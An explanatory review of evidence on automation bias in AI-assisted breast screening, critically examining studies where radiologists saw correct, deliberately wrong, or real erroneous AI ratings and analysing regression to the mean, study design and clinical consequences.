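The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. They divided the readers into two groups at 0.65 because the plot of CAD's impact suggested that this would separate readers who did worse with CAD from those who did better. Another sample of readers might have suggested a different cut-off, so a confidence interval calculated for these groups makes the result look more certain than it is. In their earlier analysis of the same trial, which used only the difficulty of the cancers, CAD went from helping to hindering at 0.6 rather than 0.5. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They got much the same pattern with other kinds of regression, which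 suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but it still comes from a single set of readers.

The regressions are least reliable at the extremes, where there are few readers. The biggest estimated loss, from 73.5% to 51.0%, is at the ability score of the single best reader. The estimates for the reader with the lowest score, 0.367, are erratic. Among interval cancers, the regressions suggest that CAD helped this reader with an easy cancer and hindered them with a hard one. Among cancers found at screening, they suggest the opposite: recall of a fairly easy cancer fell from 91% to 61%, and recall of a hard one rose from 33% to 62%. These two patterns can't both reflect a general rule about weak readers.

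It is also unclear whether wrong prompts caused the loss. CAD had failed to mark most of the harder cancers, so missing prompts are an obvious possible cause. But when the researchers separately analysed the cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not, they found no statistically significant effect in either group. They did find a loss of 12 points for the six readers on interval cancers, with a confidence interval of 1 to 22.

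### Regression to the mean

The most serious objection is that the six readers might have done worse in their second reading even without CAD. The researchers ranked readers by their performance in the unaided sessions, then used the same sessions as the baseline for measuring CAD's effect. Readers at the top of a ranking are there partly because they are good and partly because they had a good day, so they tend to score closer to the average on another day. This tendency, called regression to the mean, would look just like harm from CAD in this comparison.

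*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same mistake in trials of blood-pressure drugs. In many trials, the patients with the highest initial readings improved the most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

In the mammography trial, luck would matter most on the harder cancers, because almost everyone recalled the easier ones. The six readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If that lead was entirely luck, they would have recalled only about 31% on a second unaided reading, a fall of nearly 10 points. Their rate fell 14.5 points with CAD, so luck could explain up to two-thirds of the fall. The remaining 5 points would be only about 4 decisions. Some of the lead was probably skill, which would mean more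 of the fall was due to CAD, but the data do not show how much.

The other 44 readers made up most of the sample, so their unaided sensitivity on the easier cancers was only 0.3 points below the average for all readers. Regression to the mean could therefore account for at most 0.3 of the 1.6 points they gained.

The researchers also used the unaided readings to score how difficult each cancer was to detect, but this would have tended to hide the effects they found. A cancer that unusually many readers missed in the first set of readings would tend to look easier in the second, which would hide a loss on the harder cancers. An easier cancer would tend to look slightly harder in the second set, which would hide a gain.

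Povyakalo and colleagues reply that regression to the mean probably did not influence their results much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). They reason that if the ranking did not sort readers by sensitivity, the top readers did not get there through lucky recalls of cancers. This reply is weak because the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 50 readers a real correlation could easily fall short of significance. Sensitivity is also part of the formula for discriminating ability. The six top readers did recall more cancers without CAD than the others (79% against 75%), and the difference was largest on the harder cancers, where their sensitivity later appeared to fall with CAD.

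The feature-by-feature analysis that Alberdi and colleagues had published in 2008 gives a better answer. To avoid regression to the mean, they scored both readers and cancer features on all the sessions, with and without CAD. A lucky day in either session then affects the ranking equally, so it should not create a false loss or gain. The pattern remained in this analysis. Correct prompts made the less able readers, more than two-thirds of the sample, up to 10 points less likely to misjudge moderately difficult features, while the best 10 to 20% of readers did worse on features of about 50% difficulty.

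This makes it more likely that CAD hindered the best readers in the trial, though the evidence comes from the same 50 people. Because it concerns features that CAD had marked correctly, it doesn't show much about whether missing prompts were the cause.

Another way to avoid the problem is to rank readers on one set of cases and measure the effect of the computer on another. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) did this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, with 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. When they used the same cases for both, the less accurate radiologists seemed to benefit more from AI. Each extra point of error without AI was associated with roughly 0.3 points more improvement, and this relationship was highly significant. When they used separate cases, it was no longer significant.

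Povyakalo and colleagues could have split the trial's cancers in the same way. But there were only 15 harder cancers, so a split would have left seven or eight for measuring the effect on the six best readers.

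## What happens when radiologists are given deliberately wrong AI ratings?

The British researchers could study only the errors CAD happened to make, and CAD failed mostly on cancers that people also find difficult. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up or altering the computer's output, which lets them choose which mammograms get a wrong rating. The readers believe the ratings come from a working AI.

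Three experiments published since 2023 gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI ratings, and in all of them many radiologists followed those ratings. The ratings were BI-RADS categories, so the software's error was a wrong grade rather than a missing mark. It is harder to tell how much harm the wrong ratings did by themselves.

### The Cologne experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to give a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms taken between 2017 and 2019. A simulated AI program showed the readers a suggested category for each one. It also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the supposedly suspicious areas, which readers could turn off, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

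The first 10 mammograms were a training set, and all 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the readers good reason to trust the software. In the remaining 40, the researchers gave 12 mammograms (30%) a wrong category. If the software had been wrong 30% of the time from the start, it would have given 10 correct suggestions in a row only about 3 times in 100 (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

The table shows how often each group chose the right category. The group sizes and experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

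| Readers | Number | Average experience of mammography | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers chose the right category for about 2 of the 12 mammograms, no better than if they had picked one of the five categories at random. The very experienced readers were right on 5 or 6 of the 12. All three differences were statistically significant.

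The label "moderately experienced" overstates the experience of radiologists who had read mammograms for about a year. Only five of the 27 readers had long experience, so the study mostly tested beginners.

### What the drop in accuracy is made of

Nobody in the Cologne experiment read the mammograms without the software, and Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The wrong suggestions also went with different mammograms from the correct ones. The drop in accuracy therefore has three parts:

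drop = help from correct suggestions + harm from wrong suggestions + difference in difficulty

Help is how much better readers did with correct suggestions than they would have done alone on the same mammograms, and harm is how much worse they did with wrong ones. The difference in difficulty is how much harder the 12 wrongly rated mammograms were than the others.

Suppose the inexperienced readers, without the software, would have been right on 55% of both the correctly and the wrongly rated mammograms. Correct ratings would then have raised their accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 35.2 points. Now suppose they would have been right on 65% of the correctly rated mammograms and 45% of the wrongly rated ones. Correct ratings would then have raised their accuracy by 14.7 points, wrong ones would have lowered it by 25.2 points, and the other 20 points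 would have come from the difference in difficulty. Both cases add up to the observed 59.9 points, so the experiment's results are consistent with either.

Correct suggestions probably helped radiologists with five months' experience substantially. When the suggestions were correct, they did almost as well as radiologists with nearly 11 years' experience, which they would be unlikely to manage alone. Part of their 60-point drop when the suggestions were wrong is therefore the loss of this help.

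The wrong ratings still very likely caused some harm. If they caused none, the inexperienced readers would have done no better than chance on the 12 mammograms without the software, and the very experienced readers would have got more than half of them wrong. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers' ratings also leaned towards it, which the difficulty of the mammograms alone would not explain.

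*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compared readers with themselves. This rules out differences between readers as an explanation, but not differences between mammograms. The review's warning against applying the figures to practice is more convincing, since the AI was simulated and the first 10 cases had established its credibility.

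A stronger design would have shown each mammogram with a correct category to some readers, a wrong category to others, and no category to the rest. The groups could have switched conditions from one mammogram to the next, so that every reader read under all three.

### A larger experiment online

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI. They used their own computers, whose screens may not have shown fine details such as microcalcifications.

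Every participant saw the same 15 examinations in the same order and gave each breast a category from 1 to 5, making 30 decisions per reader and 2,760 in all. The researchers took the true category from the original clinical reports, which were based on double reading, and had another experienced reader confirm it.

The readers were told that a real AI would support them, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. Six were off by one category and the other two were off by two, with equal numbers too high and too low. The researchers kept most errors small because they thought large ones would destroy the readers' trust.

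Readers chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's rating was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 64%, while the simulated AI's was 73%. The overall figure follows from the other two, apart from rounding:

(22 × 78% + 8 × 28%) ÷ 30 = 64.7%

The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 73% by making 22 of its 30 ratings correct, so the figure is no evidence that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do. The comparison does show that readers were poor at telling the correct ratings from the wrong ones. They chose a wrong category despite a correct rating about 445 times, and the right category despite a wrong rating about 206 times. The difference of 239 decisions accounts for the 9 points by which they fell short of the AI. When readers disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time.

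### A rough estimate of unaided accuracy

This experiment also had no group that read without AI, but readers saw the AI's rating only if they clicked a button, and in 16% of the examinations they didn't click it. Their accuracy was 61% when they didn't look at the rating and 65% when they did.

If the readers' unaided accuracy had been 61% on all the mammograms, correct ratings would have raised it by 17 points and wrong ratings would have lowered it by 33, so wrong ratings would account for about two-thirds of the 50-point gap. AI would still have improved accuracy slightly overall, because correct ratings were nearly three times as common as wrong ones.

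This estimate is crude because the readers decided when to look at the AI rating. When they were right without looking, the breast was usually clearly normal or clearly abnormal. Their unaided accuracy on the full set may therefore have been lower than 61%. If so, the wrong ratings did less harm than estimated, and the correct ones helped more.

The pattern of readers' errors is better evidence that the ratings influenced them. Readers' average errors were largest on the two breasts where the AI's rating was off by two categories. Their errors also went in the same direction as the AI's in 6 of 7 wrongly rated breasts. The exception was a breast that the AI rated too high but readers, on average, did not. The paper counts seven wrongly rated breasts here, although its design had eight.

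The match in direction between the readers' errors and the AI's is weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it appears, because the rating scale has ends. A reader who misjudges a breast with a true category of 2 will nearly always rate it too high, and one who misjudges a 5 can only rate it too low. Wrong AI ratings are limited in the same way. The match in size is harder to explain without the AI's influence, but it involves only two breasts.

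### Heatmaps, case attributes and videos

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations or a change in attitude would make readers less likely to accept wrong ratings. They randomly assigned participants to one of seven groups.

Three groups took part in the first study. One saw only the AI's ratings. The second could also open a heatmap, in which red meant a high probability of cancer, yellow a low probability and green none. The third could open the heatmap and a bar chart showing how much each case attribute, such as the shape and margin of a mass and the patient's age, had supposedly contributed to the rating. A senior radiologist made both the heatmaps and the charts.

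The other four groups were in the second study and received all of these explanations. Three of them first watched a video about medical AI, which covered its strengths for one group, its weaknesses for another and both for the third. The fourth group watched no video.

Neither study found a significant difference in diagnostic errors between its groups. Readers who had explanations, or who had just watched a video about AI's pitfalls, did no better than the others.

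The null result for the heatmap is stronger evidence than the one for the case attributes. Readers opened the heatmap in 83% of the examinations where they could, but they looked at the case attributes for more than two seconds in only 9% of examinations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the attribute charts help when people read them. Accuracy was higher where readers opened the attributes more often, but those readers may have been more careful in general.

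The groups were also small, at about 13 readers each if the 92 were evenly spread. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The choice of measure may also have hidden differences. For readers with more and less experience of AI, the paper reports average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 of a category. These are close to zero because ratings that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. The AI's errors also cancelled out, because the researchers had balanced them, so a group that accepted every wrong rating could have the same average error as a group that accepted none. If the researchers compared the heatmap and video groups in the same way, the lack of a difference is weak evidence that the groups performed alike.

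### How readers reached right and wrong answers

The software recorded what each reader opened and when, so the researchers could trace the route to each decision.

Readers who had looked at a correct rating made 76% of the correct decisions. Readers who had not looked at the rating made 15%, and those who had looked at a wrong rating made 13%. The published shares add up to 104%, so they are approximate.

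Radiologists chose too high a category in 20% of all decisions and too low a category in 16%, and they made these two kinds of error in different ways.

| What happened | Share of decisions that were too high | Share of decisions that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Reader looked at a wrong rating and erred in the same direction | about 33% | 54% |
| Reader looked at a correct rating and departed from it | 46% | about 25% |
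| Reader looked at a wrong rating and erred in the opposite direction | 5% | 4% |
| Reader did not look at the rating | 17% | 18% |
| Reader was wrong by three categories | 7% | about 1% |

The shares in the first column also add up to more than 100%, so some of the decisions must appear twice.

When the AI's rating was too high, readers also rated the breast too high 58% of the time, but when it was correct, they went higher in only about one decision in eight. Even so, more of the readers' too-high ratings followed a correct AI rating than one that was too high, because the AI gave 22 correct ratings and only 4 that were too high.

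Readers followed ratings more often when they were too low. They followed these ratings down 73% of the time, whereas they went below a correct rating in about one decision in 20. Errors in this direction are more worrying for patients because they can delay a cancer diagnosis. But only four ratings were too low, so the difference between 58% and 73% may come from the particular breasts.

Spending more time did not reliably prevent errors. Readers who chose the right category despite a wrong AI rating took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all examinations. But readers who followed the AI to a category that was too high took 113 seconds, the longest of any group with a published time, and those who followed it to one that was too low took 75 seconds.

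Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that the videos made a difference on some routes. For example, readers who had not seen the positive video made 96% of the decisions that went below a correct rating. But if the groups were of equal size, 86% of readers (six of the seven groups) had not seen it. The excess amounts to about 11 decisions, which a couple of unusual readers could produce. The videos also don't seem to have had opposite effects, since readers who saw the positive video and readers who saw the negative one both made few of the correct decisions reached without looking at the AI.

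### The Milan study

The two 2023 experiments do not show how readers would have done without AI. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), a later study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, included unaided reading. The details below come from a trade-press report, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

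Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 examinations, half of which showed cancer. They read the set three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image areas that most influenced a neural network's output.

A real AI produced the recommendations, which resembled BI-RADS categories. The researchers shifted 30% of them up or down by one category without telling the readers. They left the other 70% unchanged, including any errors the AI had made.

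In half of the readings with shifted advice, the readers saw the recommendation before deciding. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of these 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, the readers decided first and then saw the recommendation. They changed a correct decision to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

The second figure is the clearest evidence in the three experiments that wrong ratings cause errors. The reader had already judged that mammogram correctly, so a hard case or a weak reader cannot explain the later error. Some readers might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, but they would have had to do so in the direction the researchers had picked.

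### Why the Milan figure is lower

The Milan figure of a third is much lower than the 72% of decisions that were wrong after a wrong rating in the online experiment, or the 80% among the inexperienced readers in Cologne. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted errors. In the 2023 experiments, any category other than the true one was an error, even if the AI had not suggested it, while the Milan team counted only decisions that followed the wrong advice.

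The online experiment allows a fairer comparison. Readers erred in the same direction as the wrong rating 73% of the time when it was too low and 58% of the time when it was too high, an average of about 65%. The Milan readers did so about half as often, so the counting method explains only a little of the difference.

The readers probably explain more of the difference in results. The Milan participants were breast radiologists, while most of the Cologne readers were close to beginners and most of the online readers saw few mammograms. The Milan readers had also read every examination alone at least a month earlier, and they worked in a controlled setting. The AI's errors there were never larger than one category, whereas two of the eight online errors were. In Cologne, the run of 10 correct suggestions had also encouraged readers to trust the AI.

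The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these matters most. The Milan figure also comes from only six readers at one hospital, and the researchers do not present it as an estimate of how often bias occurs in screening. Real software would be wrong much less than 30% of the time.

### Did the heatmaps help in Milan?

With heatmaps, the Milan readers followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when they saw it first and 17.2% when they saw it second, about half the rates without heatmaps. This seems to contradict the online experiment, where heatmaps made no difference.

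The Milan result may overstate the benefit of heatmaps. Readers saw them in the last of three rounds, when they were viewing the mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. Either the repeated viewing or the practice could have made them harder to mislead. The improvement was also smaller after statistical adjustment. When readers saw the advice first, heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice to 0.38 of their previous level, as calculated from the raw counts, but the researchers' adjusted figure is 0.56.

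The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped readers notice them. They shifted the category but, as far as the published description shows, kept the heatmap from the unaltered AI. A reader might have seen a bright spot over a mass next to a category that was too low, which would have been a clue. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap and category come from the same faulty calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

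Despite his own result, Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises trainees to treat them as a reason to look again.

### What a wrong category means for a patient

In these experiments, a reader could choose the wrong category without harming anyone. According to RSNA, a BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. Radiologists usually send women in categories 1 and 2 back to routine screening, bring women in category 3 back for more images after about six months, and recommend a biopsy for categories 4 and 5. The consequence of an error therefore depends on which categories the reader confuses.

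| True category | Category the reader accepts | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 3 | An extra check after about six months, with the worry that goes with it |
| 3 | 2 | No early check, which rarely matters because few findings in this category are cancer |
| 3 | 4 | A biopsy that was probably unnecessary |
| 4 | 3 | A delay of about six months before a possible cancer gets a biopsy |
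| 5 | 4 | A biopsy either way |

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues left category 1 out of the true ratings because radiologists use 1 and 2 almost interchangeably. They treated a 4 given in place of a 5 and a 3 given in place of a 4 as equal errors, although only the second would keep a woman from a biopsy. An accuracy of 28% therefore does not mean that readers missed 72% of cancers.

No one can tell from this experiment how many cancers the readers would have missed, because the true categories were the opinions of experienced readers and the researchers did not separate benign from malignant findings. A breast with a true category of 4 might have contained a cancer or a harmless lump.

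The participants also could not ask for more images, because the researchers wanted a final assessment and excluded category 0. In screening, a reader who disagrees with the AI can recall the woman for further tests, but the participants had to choose a category from four images. This probably increased the number of wrong categories, though the option of recall would not help a woman whose reader accepted a falsely reassuring rating and so did not recall her.

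Counting only category errors can also understate the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose a BI-RADS category and a care plan after seeing a risk estimate that was sometimes wrong. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce their accuracy on categories but led to significantly worse plans. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the right category, they still changed the plan to follow the wrong estimate. They chose a wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

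## Do the real errors of deep-learning systems mislead screening readers?

The researchers in Cologne and Milan, and those who ran the online experiment, chose which mammograms would get a wrong rating. Two other studies gave breast screening readers the unaltered output of deep-learning software from the company Lunit. With AI, readers in both studies recalled fewer women, and some of the women they no longer recalled had cancer. It is harder to tell how much of this change was a response to the software's mistakes.

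### The Nottingham study

*Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with 10 readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The University of Nottingham team published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

The readers read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with the software, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. The screen showed a prompt for every region that scored 10 or more.

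The researchers knew from pathology or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancer that the software detected | 26 |
| Cancer that the software missed | 14 |
| Normal, with false-positive prompts | 14 |
| Normal, correctly left unmarked | 6 |

The software was therefore wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

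On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the ten readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This corresponds to recalling 10 of the 14 cancers without AI and 5 or 6 with it.

The study had only ten readers, but their results were consistent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in scores. The researchers used a test that ranks the changes between the two rounds. With ten pairs of scores, its smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.002. If each pair was one reader's two scores, all ten readers must have done worse with AI.

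The small number of cancers is a bigger limitation. A different set of 14 cancers that the software missed might have been easier or harder for readers to dismiss, and adding more readers would not solve that problem.

### False prompts did not lead to more false recalls

Readers recalled fewer healthy women with AI than without it, despite its false-positive prompts. On the 14 normal cases with such prompts, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it (p = 0.004). The median reader correctly dismissed 3 of these cases without AI and 5 or 6 with it.

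AuntMinnie reproduces one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three false prompts. Two, each with a score of 35, were on the left breast, one on each view. The third, with a score of 10, was on the right breast. Without AI, 6 of the 10 readers marked a harmless area as a reason for recall, but only 2 did with AI.

One likely reason is the low threshold for showing a prompt. A score of 35 out of 100 draws attention to a spot but also indicates low suspicion. The Swedish study discussed below counted only scores of 40 or more as positive, so this mammogram would have counted as negative. A reader who was already worried about the left breast could reasonably have found a 35 reassuring.

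The readers also could not have recalled many more of these women, because the median reader had already recalled 11 of the 14 without AI. English screening recalls about 4 women in 100. These normal mammograms probably looked suspicious to both people and the software, and the large share of cancers in the set may have made the readers more cautious. A false prompt might have a different effect on a mammogram that looks normal to everyone, but this set had few of those.

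Experience may have helped too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The Nottingham readers were mostly veterans, so trainees may not be as good at dismissing false prompts.

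Taib's team concludes that vendors should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but without increasing the number of prompts. These aims conflict for a given algorithm, because lowering its threshold to mark more cancers also adds prompts. Achieving both would require software that better distinguishes cancers from harmless spots.

### Were the readers stricter in the second round?

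The readers recalled fewer women both when the software had missed a cancer and when it had marked a harmless spot. They may simply have been stricter about recall in the second round. The odds of recall, used above to compare the British readers with and without CAD, give a rough idea of how much of the drop this could explain.

| Type of case | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Fall in the odds of recall |
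|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the software missed | 71% | 39% | 3.8 times |
| Normal, with false-positive prompts | 79% | 61% | 2.4 times |

If false prompts had no effect of their own and readers became stricter to the same degree on every case, their odds of recalling a cancer the software missed would also have fallen by a factor of 2.4. Sensitivity would then have dropped from 71% to about 50%. The remaining 11-point drop, to 39%, would be the specific effect of the software missing the cancer.

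The true split could differ in either direction. If low scores reassured readers about the normal cases, the readers had become less strict than this calculation assumes, and more than 11 points would be due to the missed cancers. If false prompts made readers more likely to recall, as they did with the inexperienced readers of brain scans, more than 21 points would be due to strictness. The calculation also treats medians as averages.

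AI could have caused a stricter second round, because readers who see software leave many regions unmarked may demand more evidence before recalling anyone. But the order of the sessions could also have caused it, since every reader had AI in the second round. The organisers of the British CAD trial avoided this problem by randomising the order. Six weeks is long enough for readers to forget most images. If they remembered some, they would probably have repeated their first decisions on them, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it was.

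Cases that the software got right would help to separate these explanations. If readers had become stricter for reasons unrelated to the prompts, they should also have recalled fewer women whose mammograms the software had correctly left unmarked. But the study had only six such cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers acknowledge this shortage and also list the use of a single vendor's software and the readers' limited experience with AI among the study's weaknesses.

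### No prompt, or a prompt in the wrong place?

In the 2004 British follow-up studies, the gap between readers with and without CAD was about twice as large for unmarked cancers as for incorrectly marked ones, so it matters whether the 14 missed cancers had no prompts or prompts in the wrong place.

The published descriptions of the Nottingham study do not establish whether the software marked something else on the images in the 14 missed cases or marked nothing at all. Taib and colleagues call the cases false negatives in their abstract, without saying whether there were prompts elsewhere. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that the software "failed to highlight the correct area", which fits both possibilities. He advises readers not to let a "clean" AI result reduce their vigilance, which assumes that the images had no prompts, but nothing he quotes establishes that.

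The fall from 71% to 39% depends on the threshold as well as on these cancers. A cancer case had no prompts only if every region on all four images scored below 10. With a higher threshold, the same software reading the same 60 mammograms would have left more cancers completely unmarked, along with some of the 14 normal cases that had false prompts.

### Reading times and eye movements

Readers using AI took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no visible prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The AI can place a prompt on the same abnormality in both views of the breast, so four prompts may mark only two suspicious places.

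The prompts did not necessarily cause the extra nine seconds, because cases with many prompts probably contain more things that need a close look. If the prompts caused the whole delay, and every case had four, they would add 12.5 hours a year for a reader at the NHS minimum of 5,000 cases a year.

The eye-tracking measured fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Readers looking at cancers the software had missed made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On normal cases with false prompts, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract and the passage Hall quotes from the paper both report them for the false prompts.

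Fixations did not change significantly on cases where the software was right. This is some evidence against a simple effect of session order, since growing used to the images should have changed how readers looked at all of them. But finding a significant change in one group of cases and not in another does not prove that the groups differ.

Pesapane uses these measurements to explain the missed cancers, writing that the readers' visual search "contracted". But the differences are small. Over 30 seconds, 0.47 fixations per second comes to about 14 fixations and 0.44 to about 13. One fewer fixation could make a reader miss a tumour, but it would be surprising if this alone made the median reader miss four or five cancers out of 14. It is at least as likely that readers looked at some of the cancers and decided that they were harmless. In a Dutch eye-tracking study, Gommers and colleagues found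 that readers spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast.

### The Swedish reader study

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used far more mammograms but only three readers, two of whom were authors of the paper. The 758 mammograms came from screening at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years of the screen, and half from women who stayed healthy for that long. The readers did not know the proportion.

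The study reproduced the full Swedish double-reading process. Two radiologists shared the first reading, and a third did the second reading without knowing the result of the first. Two of the three then discussed any case that either reading had flagged. They did all of this without AI and repeated it with AI after six weeks.

The screen showed a score for each breast and a prompt for each region that scored at least 10. The software classed an examination as positive if its highest score was 40 or more. An earlier study had set this threshold so that the software would wrongly flag about as many healthy women as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening.

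| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

The study readers recalled far more women, both with and without cancer, than the original radiologists had. Half the women on the study list had cancer, whereas the original radiologists had read a normal screening list, in which cancer is rare. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually sensed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. Part of the difference may have other causes, because the study readers were different radiologists and did not have the women's biopsy history or reported symptoms, as the original radiologists did.

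The same effect probably explains the many false recalls in Nottingham, where two-thirds of the women had cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a separate double-reading experiment and gives a similar warning about its own set of cases.

With AI, the Swedish readers missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23 out of 379 cancers. Over the same two rounds, the number of healthy women they recalled fell from 124 to 53. Their discriminating ability rose from 0.48 to 0.61, but this measure gives a percentage point of missed cancers the same weight as a percentage point of false recalls, and few patients would weight them equally.

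### Two kinds of automation bias

With AI, the readers' sensitivity moved about halfway from their unaided level to that of the software alone, and their specificity moved about two-thirds of the way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe this as a shift in the readers' operating point, or the balance they strike between missing cancers and recalling healthy women.

They distinguish this shift in operating point from a second kind of automation bias, in which readers make more errors of every sort because they accept whatever the software suggests. Unlike the second kind, which nobody would want, the shift trades one type of error for another, and a screening programme might want it, for example to make strict and lenient readers more alike.

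Shifting towards the software's operating point lowered sensitivity here because the study readers were recalling a third of the healthy women, far more than the software flagged. The original radiologists had lower sensitivity than the software and slightly higher specificity, so the same shift would have led them to recall more women with cancer and a few more healthy women.

*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who used different software. With AI, the general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose to about the specialists' level. This improvement in actual use is compatible with both reader studies, because the average detection rate can rise even while readers miss more of the particular cancers that the software misses.

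### Which decisions changed?

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also compared each reader's decisions between the two rounds. Nearly all the changes went from positive to negative. The first reader, a role that two radiologists shared, changed 66 decisions from positive to negative and 2 from negative to positive. The second reader changed 102 and 4, respectively.

Ordinary inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions, as it did in the British CAD trial, so the imbalance is strong evidence that something made the readers less willing to recall. The fixed order of the sessions is again a possible cause. But the odds of recall fell by a factor of about three for healthy women and only 1.4 for women with cancer. If the readers had only become less willing to recall, both odds would have fallen by about the same factor, so the readers must also have got some useful information from the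 software.

This reassuring information was a low score or the absence of a prompt where the reader had seen something. The readers saw the scores and the prompts together, so the study can't show which of the two persuaded them. About two-thirds of the 168 reversals from positive to negative were right, because the women were healthy. The other 57 were in women with cancer, some of whom were still recalled because the other reader flagged them.

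Most reversals were on examinations the readers had been unsure about. They had rated each examination from 1 to 5, on a scale similar to BI-RADS, and 161 of the 168 reversals were on examinations they had rated 3. The first reader reversed only 2 of the 106 examinations rated 4 or 5.

The type of finding also mattered. The next table covers only the first reader, because the second reader's counts by type of finding do not match that reader's total. An examination with several findings appears in more than one row. Architectural distortion is breast tissue pulled out of its normal pattern, and asymmetry is an area that is denser in one breast than in the other.

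| Finding | Judged positive without AI | Changed to negative with AI | Cancers among those changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Mass | 244 | 38 | 19 |
| Asymmetry | 75 | 17 | 3 |
| Architectural distortion | 100 | 29 | 6 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that readers were more likely to be wrongly persuaded to drop subtle findings, such as distortion and asymmetry, than clear ones, such as microcalcifications. Their counts only partly support this. The first reader did drop subtle findings more often, but was usually right to do so. The reader wrongly changed 5% of positive examinations for microcalcifications, 8% for masses, 4% for asymmetry and 6% for distortion. Readers rarely dropped microcalcifications, but when they did, the woman usually had cancer.

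Reversals were more clearly related to the number of findings. The first reader reversed 25% of positive examinations with one suspicious sign, 22% of those with two, and 7% (4 of 58) of those with three or more.

The study is less useful for judging whether experience protects readers. The second reader reversed 41% of positive decisions, compared with 21% for the first reader. The paper describes the second reader as more experienced in one place, but elsewhere it lists that reader as having more than 5 years of breast imaging experience and the other two as having more than 10.

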